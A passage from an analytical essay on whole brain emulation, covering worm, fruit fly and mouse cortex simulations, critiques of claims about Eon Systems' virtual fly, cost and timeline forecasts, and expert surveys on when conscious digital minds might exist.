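| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of each molecule |
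| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind their report expected an emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. A more detailed, molecular model would need a vast amount of simple information and an enormous computer. A coarser model of brain regions would run on a modest computer, but its builders would have to understand what each region does.

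Sandberg and Bostrom compare brain emulation to a program that emulates an old computer. Such a program usually reproduces the contents of the computer's memory and how the processor changes them, and ignores the electronics. But if the computer produced a video effect with analogue circuits, the emulator may have to simulate those circuits too. A brain emulation might similarly need to simulate chemistry in some places and only spikes in others.

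The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, thought its report did not deal with the hardest part, "system identification", which means working out what an unknown component does. He says in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the report concentrates on recording the brain's structure. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its receptors, which help determine how strongly it acts.

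Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several scales rather than one, because a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. The scales include the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons, the variety of cell types, whether the synapses can change, and whether the model includes neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. They rated existing models on ten such scales, and none scored highly on all of them. They consider it unresolved which details an emulation needs, and think only experiments can answer the question.

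### Plasticity and complexity

Susan Greenfield argues in the 2012 symposium that uploading would be very difficult because neurons adapt to new situations, so a simulation would have to include the chemical machinery that lets them change. Chalmers replies that this is only a difference in degree, since a program can simulate both how a neuron behaves at the moment and how it adapts. He accepts that such a simulation may be unrealistic in the near term, but sees little reason to think it will still be impossible in a few centuries.

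Chalmers is right that plasticity is no obstacle in principle, since a simulation can include rules for how synapses change. But Greenfield's point means that engineers would have to learn those rules from living tissue, because a scan of a dead brain can at best record the strength of its synapses at one moment. An upload whose synapses could not change might manage a short conversation but remember nothing about it the next day.

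Chalmers's argument for human-level AI requires that people be able to emulate the brain before long. Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex for this. Chalmers answers that he allowed centuries for this reason, and he is a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that decades might be enough. Plotnitsky also suggested that making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning. Chalmers replies that the copy need not be exact, as long as its components stay within the range of the brain's ordinary fluctuations.

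This is a good answer to the demand for an exact copy, since drinking coffee also changes a person's brain without making them a different person. But engineers would need to know which components are essential and which fluctuations are noise. A drifting chemical level might look like noise in a one-minute recording but control hunger over a day. Attempts to simulate small animals have already run into this problem.

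### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced the neurons by hand through printed micrographs because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, through which electrical signals pass directly from cell to cell. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, nobody had turned the map into an emulation of the whole nervous system.

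The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, links a worm's simulated neurons to a simulated body that can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body but receive no signals from it. The builders had recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated others from related channels in different animals.

A more recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), does close this loop. It contains 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. Its builders checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. The wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, so an optimization program adjusted the synapses until the relationships between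 the neurons' activity resembled those in recordings of real worms. Removing the connections impaired forward movement, which shows that the network contributed to it. But the model's success does not show that anyone could work out the synapses' strengths from the map.

The map also leaves out some of the ways neurons communicate. In a 2023 experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The way signals travelled often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells with no synapse between them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that none of the worm simulations includes neuropeptides, although the worm has more than 300.

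Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. Both still behave like worms, so a simulation of a typical worm may not need some of this detail. But uploading requires simulating a particular individual, and the detail could matter for that.

Researchers can also predict the worm's neural activity without using the map. In a 2024 study, they trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could then predict brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The study's figures imply that predictions six to nine times as long would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations in the loose sense, because nothing in them has to correspond to a connection in a worm. A close match to recorded activity therefore doesn't by itself show that a program has copied a brain's causal structure.

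### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly offers a more impressive test of what wiring can explain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from a map of an adult female's brain, giving every neuron the same simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule.

Each neuron has a voltage, *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and a quantity *g* that represents the input it is receiving. Between spikes, they change as follows:

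d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5,

where time is in milliseconds. The first equation makes the voltage move towards a level set by the input, and the second makes the input die away. If no more input arrives, the voltage leaks back to −52.

When one neuron fires, the value of *g* in each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later. The change is 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two neurons, positive if the first neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. If the second neuron's voltage then reaches −45 millivolts, it fires too, returns to −52, and cannot respond again for 2.2 milliseconds. With these values, a single volley of input must arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire.

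The map supplied the number of synapses. Another program had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues used these predictions to decide whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. They took the other constants from earlier research, except for the 0.275, which they chose so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the mouthpart the fly feeds with.

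They then tested whether the wiring mattered. With the real connections, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in all 100 simulations. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one of 100. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour came from the fly's wiring and not from the simple rule or the choice of 0.275.

The model also made predictions that are not obvious from the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the grooming neuron strongly, and imaging in living flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, which cancels out the group's direct effect.

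The model failed to predict that activating a type of neuron called Phantom can make a fly extend its proboscis. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so activating it may free other neurons from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so there was no inhibition to remove. The model also failed to show the importance of a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves out neuropeptides, gap junctions and the shapes of neurons.

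Shiu and colleagues also assumed that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in a fly, was inhibitory everywhere. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Some of the model's success therefore depends on knowing whether connections excite or inhibit neurons, which the wiring diagram does not show.

### What the 91 and 95 per cent measure

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent agreed. Most of the predictions concerned whether a type of neuron would respond to a taste or was involved in a particular behaviour, so the figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduced. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

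Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that later gave the model a virtual body, reports a higher figure. Its announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* applies this figure to the behaviour of a simulated fly, but the 2024 model had no body, and the experiments used real flies.

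The 95 per cent figure most likely comes from a single experiment on 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate each type in living flies and watched whether the flies lifted the largest segment of the proboscis.

| Prediction | Segment lifted | Segment not lifted |
|---|---|---|
| It will lift | 10 | 1 |
| It will not lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95 per cent), but 92 of the types had no effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm. Excluding this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls from 91 to 84 per cent. That is still strong for such a simple model, but it concerns a few well-studied circuits for feeding and grooming.

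### A virtual body for the fly

In March 2026, Eon released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. Alex Wissner-Gross, one of the company's founders, called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

The company's own technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as an integration of existing models. The brain is mainly the 2024 model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the program then reads the activity of a few output neurons to decide what the body should do. The brain and the body contribute differently to each behaviour:

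| Behaviour | What the brain model does | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Sets the forward speed | A controller trained to imitate how real flies move their legs |
| Turning | Activates two types of steering neuron | A rule for how far their activity turns the body |
| Grooming | Carries signals from touch neurons to neurons that trigger grooming | Virtual dust, and a controller for the movements |
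| Feeding | Carries signals from taste neurons to MN9 | Virtual food, and a link from MN9 to the proboscis |

The fly also has a simulated visual system, built from a separate model, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

Eon's choice of output neurons was reasonable, since experiments had linked them to the behaviours in question. But a fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body, and Eon used only a handful. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, points out that the team picked them by hand. Eon says that it also chose by hand how strongly they would affect the movements. It compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let one predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also explains why the demonstration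 falls short of an emulation. In a real fly, the engine includes the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's model lacks one.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that realistic walking can be misleading. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton's team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The creature walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network might also produce walking if someone connected it to the body the way Eon did.

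The sphinx is a strong objection to treating the fly's gait as evidence of a successful upload, but the fly's wiring may still have contributed to its behavior. Eon's brain model also determines whether sugar leads to feeding and whether dust leads to grooming. A better control would keep the body and the hand-chosen links the same, shuffle the connections in the brain, and see whether the fly still did the right thing at the right time. The 2024 experiment with shuffled connections suggests that feeding would fail. Outsiders could not easily check this in March because, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body.

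Philip Shiu, first author on the 2024 study, worked on it at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now Eon's head of engineering. He also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Brunton, one of the critics, and a colleague discussed a possible collaboration with Eon in 2025, but it never came about. These ties are a reason not to treat the company's announcement as independent confirmation of the 2024 results, though they do not discredit the results themselves, which appeared in *Nature* with their data. Shiu acknowledged to The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and said that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

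### Flies that play video games

The map behind Eon's fly covers only the brain, but a newer one also includes the nerve cord. TechSpot reported that in September 2026 Google Research announced this map of an adult male fly's central nervous system, made with Janelia and other partners. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections.

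Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which each frame of Doom stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons, while other neurons operate the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons in the hope that the fly will learn. In another project, the fly plays Super Mario 64, and a video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls.

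*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one builder's more elaborate version, which simulates 166,700 neurons with the constants from Shiu and colleagues' model. It has 25.6 million connections, counting each connected pair of neurons once, however many synapses they share. A webcam serves as the fly's eyes, and the simulated motor neurons drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors send signals back to the simulated nervous system. The simulation runs on an ordinary graphics card at almost one and a half times the speed of a real fly's nervous system.

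Computing power is evidently no longer the main obstacle to simulating a fly at this level of detail. Connecting the simulation to the world is the difficult part. In this project, ordinary software detects motion in the webcam picture and passes the result to neurons that would respond to motion in a real fly, which bypasses the earlier stages of the fly's vision. The program then reduces the activity of the leg neurons to two speeds, one for each motor. The builder decided what the signals would mean at both ends, and the map determines what happens in between.

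The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and concludes, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that most do not show a complete path from sensation to movement through the fly's nervous system. One demonstration involved Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. The demonstration also made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault says "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects where programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the simulated brain or adjusted the brain's connections until the system performed well.

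Even without these shortcuts, a map gives only part of what a simulation needs. Mineault explains that the map records how many synapses join two neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, how long signals take to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Researchers can get surprisingly far with a fly by guessing these values, partly because the wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines much of how the brain works. Learning plays a larger part in a mammal's cortex. A person's memories probably depend on the strengths of particular synapses, whereas the fly models estimate the strength of a connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a constant.

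### The mouse cortex

The largest simulation with detailed neurons is also the one based least on an individual brain. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, which took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model is more detailed than the fly simulations in that it represents the parts of each neuron separately. Anton Arkhipov, a member of the team, is another co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

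Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. The largest volume researchers had reconstructed in detail by 2025 was a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons, and people had corrected only a small fraction of the software's tracing. The team therefore had to generate most of the model's connections from general data about which kinds of neurons tend to connect. The model resembled a mouse's cortex in how many connections of each kind it had, but it didn't reproduce the wiring of any particular mouse. It also lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and it had no body to control.

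The mouse cortex simulation therefore shows that a supercomputer can handle millions of detailed neurons at once, which emulating a mouse would require, but not that the simulated cortex can do anything a mouse's cortex does. Other teams have run simulations close to the scale of a human brain, but with much simpler neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues treat these as tests of feasibility too.

A complete map would not be enough to fix this, because modellers also need recordings of how the neurons behave. By 2025 no one had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best attempts covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Most of them used calcium imaging, which usually takes 1 to 30 pictures a second and so misses individual spikes in many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's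 brain will remain extremely difficult because of physical limits. They plan to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and apply the results to maps of larger brains. If this works, it will solve much of Koene's problem, but nobody yet knows whether rules learned from worms, fish and flies will be accurate enough for mammals.

### From behaviour to experience

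The fly results give some support to the idea behind emulation. Shiu and colleagues built their model from the connections between neurons and a simple rule for each neuron, without programming in how feeding works. The model correctly identified many of the neurons that control feeding in real flies. This is a small example of what Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, a model that works without a theory of the whole brain. But the results cover short chains of events from a taste or a touch to a movement, so they give little evidence about whether the same method could capture a decision or a memory.

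Most of the errors probably come from ordinary biology that the models leave out, such as neuropeptides and neurons that are active without stimulation. Programmers could add these, so the errors do not support the view that neurons do something no program can reproduce. It would be more troubling for Chalmers if a model included everything known about a worm's neurons and still could not predict its behaviour, but no existing model is complete enough to test this fairly.

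These results don't show whether the simulation experiences anything, because the researchers measured only neural activity and movement. They count MN9 firing in the model as a prediction that the fly will extend its proboscis, and that prediction is equally accurate whether or not the program tastes anything sweet.

Mineault states that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", partly in response to someone online who worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. The claim is very plausible, and almost every theory of consciousness discussed so far allows it. Even Chalmers could agree about these particular programs, since they lack a fly brain's fine-grained organization. But Mineault's technical objections show only that the programs are poor copies of a fly, and a poor copy could still have some experience of its own if simple organization is enough for that.

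Functionalists and biological naturalists would disagree only about a much better copy, in which the neurons affected one another just as a particular fly's do. Such a copy would need something like the electrical rhythms that van Swinderen recorded in flies. Shiu and colleagues' model has no such rhythms at rest, because its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates the model. Programmers could add the rhythms to a later version, but Godfrey-Smith would not accept simulated rhythms in place of real ones.

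## What the answers imply for when digital minds could exist

A digital mind is a conscious mind realised in a computer, whether engineers copy it from a brain or build it another way. If Chalmers is right, the first accurate emulation of a human brain will be a digital mind, but if Godfrey-Smith is right, that emulation could run on an ordinary computer without experiencing anything. Predicting when an emulation will work is therefore different from predicting when one will be conscious. The two are easy to confuse because several forecasts of each fall around the middle of this century.

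### Dates for a working emulation

The older estimates are mostly about computers. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when machines would be powerful enough to run a human brain if Moore's law held and chips kept doubling in capacity every couple of years. They gave 2019 for a network of spiking neurons and 2033 for a model that also tracks the currents and voltages inside each neuron. Chalmers was more cautious and allowed roughly three centuries for the whole job, but he called his figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and admitted that they were not science.

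Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gives a more detailed forecast in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would push the human date towards the end of the century.

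In a May 2026 article about the report, the Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fly, and says a human emulation is probably "a few decades away". But the article quotes Schons and his co-author Anton Arkhipov, so it is not independent support for Schons's dates.

Neuroscientists outside this group are less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in late 2024. Some were experts on how brains store memories, and the rest had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. They gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were:

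| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The figure of 2125 is rough, because respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only about 12 per cent of the memory experts and 7 per cent of the conference group replied. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. This definition does not require the emulation to have experiences, so a functionalist and a biological naturalist could give the same dates.

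The neuroscientists expect a simulated worm more than ten years after Schons expects a simulated fly, although a fly has over 400 times as many neurons. Schons points out that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that current software cannot follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms therefore cover less than a third of their neurons. This explains why a fly might be simulated first, but a fly would also be hard to simulate, since nobody has recorded every neuron in an adult fly either.

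Eon Systems, the company that gave a simulated fly a virtual body, has the most ambitious target. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years. According to Schons, the mapping programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Unless Eon can map a mouse brain much faster, it will have to fill in most of the wiring from averages, as the builders of the mouse cortex simulation did.

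Eon Systems also acknowledges that its fly model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. Whether the company meets its target for the mouse may depend on what counts as an emulation. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the excitement about the fly by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

### What sets the pace

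Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons give broadly similar estimates of what emulation would cost:

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Wiring map, if software does nearly all the proofreading | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars for each new fly | Low hundreds of millions for the first mouse | About $100 billion for the first human |
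| First emulation | $100 million to a few hundred million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions |
| Schons's date | About 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |

The cost estimates for humans are not quite consistent, because the map alone is estimated to cost more than the whole emulation. Schons estimates the cost of the map by scaling up from a mouse at current prices for microscopes and data storage. The whole emulation could cost tens of billions only if those prices fall considerably.

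The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals. At that price, a human map would still cost $8.6 trillion. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

Most of the expense is in proofreading, which means correcting places where the software has split one neuron or merged two. Schons says this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and proofreading the map another $7 to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

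Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, because of three recent advances:

- Expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge brain tissue up to twenty times, so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, which makes it easier to tell neighbouring neurons apart.
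- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. It reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

Schons puts the cost of proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. Even if PATHFINDER cut that to an eightieth, the cost would still be nearly $900 million, so his estimate also depends on the barcodes or on further improvements in the software.

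Recording living brains is a harder problem, and it probably explains much of the disagreement over dates. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human.

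Zanichelli and colleagues say that the capacity to collect such data has grown roughly fivefold each decade. If this continued, researchers could record a whole mouse brain in about 40 years and a whole human brain in about 85. The figures in the last paragraph imply growth of about twelvefold a decade, which would shorten the wait to about 26 and 55 years. Both calculations leave out the difficulty of seeing neurons deep inside a large living brain. Even at the faster rate, complete human recordings would become possible only around 2080, more than thirty years after Schons expects a human emulation.

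His forecast is much earlier because it relies on inferring the activity of human neurons from scans of dead tissue, using rules learned from small animals. He admits this is speculative.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists whether an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories if it were based on the animal's perfectly preserved brain and recordings from other members of its species. The neuroscientists were divided, with a median estimate of a 40 per cent chance. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded that animal's cells while it was alive.

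These doubts matter most to someone who wants to be uploaded. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. If computation is enough for consciousness, such an emulation could be a digital mind years or decades before anyone uploads a particular person.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Schons estimates that a simulation using the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20 graphics processors (the chips that also run most AI) for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 of these processors. Simulating five minutes of activity took about ten hours, 120 times as long as it would take in the brain. The team had to guess most of the wiring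 from a scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show individual neurons.

The dates that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for computing power were therefore not far off, but Zanichelli and colleagues think that a shortage of biological data now holds the field back more than hardware does. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. With so few people involved, the timeline could change considerably depending on whether even one large donor or government programme supports the work.

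### Dates for a conscious machine

Dainton wrote in 2002 that if the mind were purely computational, which he doubts, computers might generate conscious lives indistinguishable from ours "within the next half century or so" (by about 2052). Steinhart's conscious ghost of 2056 dates from the same decade.

His timing also relied heavily on hardware forecasts. He cited one that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power as early as 2010 and a more conservative one of about 2025. He recognized that a simulation would also need detailed knowledge of the brain's structure and workings, and thought researchers might gather it over the next few decades. That knowledge has advanced more slowly than computing power. Even if the mind is computational, a human emulation by 2052 would require Schons's optimistic schedule to hold.

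Caviola and Saad (2025) asked directly about consciousness in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveying 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

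The median participant thought there was a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chances of this happening by particular years were:

| By the end of | Median chance |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Unlike Dainton's date, these figures include participants' doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. They also allow for events that might prevent anyone from creating a digital mind. The most common worry was a global catastrophe, and other participants mentioned regulation or a deliberate decision not to go ahead. The small figure for 2025 shows that some participants took seriously the possibility that a digital mind might exist before anyone recognized it.

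Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important, because they recruited partly through research groups on the subject, which people who reject the idea seldom join. The median answer for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters. The forecasters, whose job is prediction, were the most doubtful, but there were only seven of them, too few to establish much.

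A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, also from 2025, partly guards against this bias. Caviola and Saad report that the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience had an even chance of existing. But AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness, and their agreement with the public suggests that technical knowledge made little difference. All these answers predate the rapid progress in AI since early 2025.

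### Copied brains and other AI

The participants distinguished between what could be conscious and what would be conscious first. Caviola and Saad asked about both:

| Type of system | Median chance that it could be conscious in principle | Median chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
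| Other, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind ever | – | 20% |

Brain simulations rank highest in the first column because, if consciousness depends on the brain's computations, a sufficiently detailed emulation will perform the right ones even if nobody knows which they are. No other kind of AI comes with that guarantee. A language model might write excellent prose and prove theorems but still lack whatever computations produce experience. Some participants suggested that experience might need a kind of recursion or self-monitoring that language models do not have.

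Machine learning ranks first in the second column mainly because it already exists and attracts enormous investment. Companies improve it because it is useful, and they might create a conscious system unintentionally, which is unlikely to happen with human brain emulation. Several participants also doubted that emulation would arrive soon, and one mentioned that parts of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that ended in 2023, had failed to meet their ambitious goals.

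Investment increases the chance of a capable machine, but that machine may not be conscious. Some participants thought that if today's systems are not conscious, they are evidence that intelligence can exist without experience. More money would then produce more intelligence, but there would be no particular reason to expect experience as well. Others warned against habitually assuming that consciousness must require something more than AI has achieved so far. Ten years ago, many people would have regarded a machine that could discuss its own feelings as a strong candidate for consciousness. Because such machines arrived gradually, few people reconsidered whether machines might be conscious.

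The second group has a point about the habit, but the first group better explains why these systems talk as they do. A language model learns from text written by people who have feelings, so it would probably produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. An emulation would instead say it was in pain because it reproduced the processes that make a person say so, which a functionalist would count as better evidence of feeling, though a biological naturalist would not.

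AI might also make emulation arrive sooner. It already speeds up brain mapping, where programs such as PATHFINDER replace much of the proofreading, but Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much. Researchers have to keep animals, prepare tissue, wait for chemical reactions and run microscopes, and many of these steps depend on the one before. If ten years of a twenty-year project were physical work that AI could not speed up, the project would still take ten years even if AI did the rest instantly.

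This is a good argument against expecting a human emulation within a few years of some breakthrough in AI, but it is less convincing as a defence of Schons's particular dates. He says the most important unsolved problem is inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules. AI cannot solve this without good experimental data, but it might learn much more from the data than people could, and might also choose more informative experiments. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists in 2024, so the respondents may well have underestimated how much AI could help in these ways.

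Highly capable AI will probably come before a human emulation. Without much help from AI, emulation will take decades, and any AI that speeds it up dramatically will have to exist first. The first digital mind could still be an emulation, because the AI might have no experience while the emulation it helped to build does.

### How the substrate limits the probability

A simple calculation can separate the question of substrate from the engineering. Let *s* be the chance that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Assuming it is, let *e* be the chance that someone will run a suitable brain emulation by a given year, and *a* the chance that someone will run a suitable AI not copied from a brain by then. A system is suitable if it performs the computations that consciousness requires, so *a* may be much lower than the chance of human-level AI.

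If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). The chance of a digital mind by that year is therefore

*P* = *s*[1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

The following numbers are purely illustrative:

| *s* | *e* | *a* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

Increasing the chance of a suitable emulation from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the result by only 6 percentage points. If a suitable emulation were certain, the result would be 0.5, and further engineering progress could not raise it. Much greater confidence in functionalism, moving *s* from 0.5 to 0.9, would raise the result by 18 points without any change in the technology.

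The two routes are probably not independent. If advanced AI helps people build emulations, the routes will tend to succeed together. In the extreme case where a suitable emulation arrives only if a suitable AI does too, the result in the first two rows is 0.20, because whenever emulation produces a digital mind, the other route produces one as well. Dependence can change the result, but cannot raise it above the limit set by *s*.

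The limit applies only to minds that consist of running programs. Godfrey-Smith and Seth allow that other kinds of machine might be conscious, so a full forecast of artificial consciousness would need a separate estimate for those machines. The dates for brain emulation on ordinary computers would be of little help in making that estimate.

The same formula shows how much the forecasts Caviola and Saad collected depend on participants' philosophical views about whether digital minds are possible. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible and a 50 per cent chance that one will exist by 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives roughly a 56 per cent chance of a digital mind by 2050 if digital minds are possible, though the two medians may come from different people. Someone who accepted that 56 per cent but gave only a 50 per cent chance that digital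 minds are possible would put the chance of one by 2050 at 28 per cent. If they gave a 20 per cent chance that digital minds are possible, the result would be 11 per cent.

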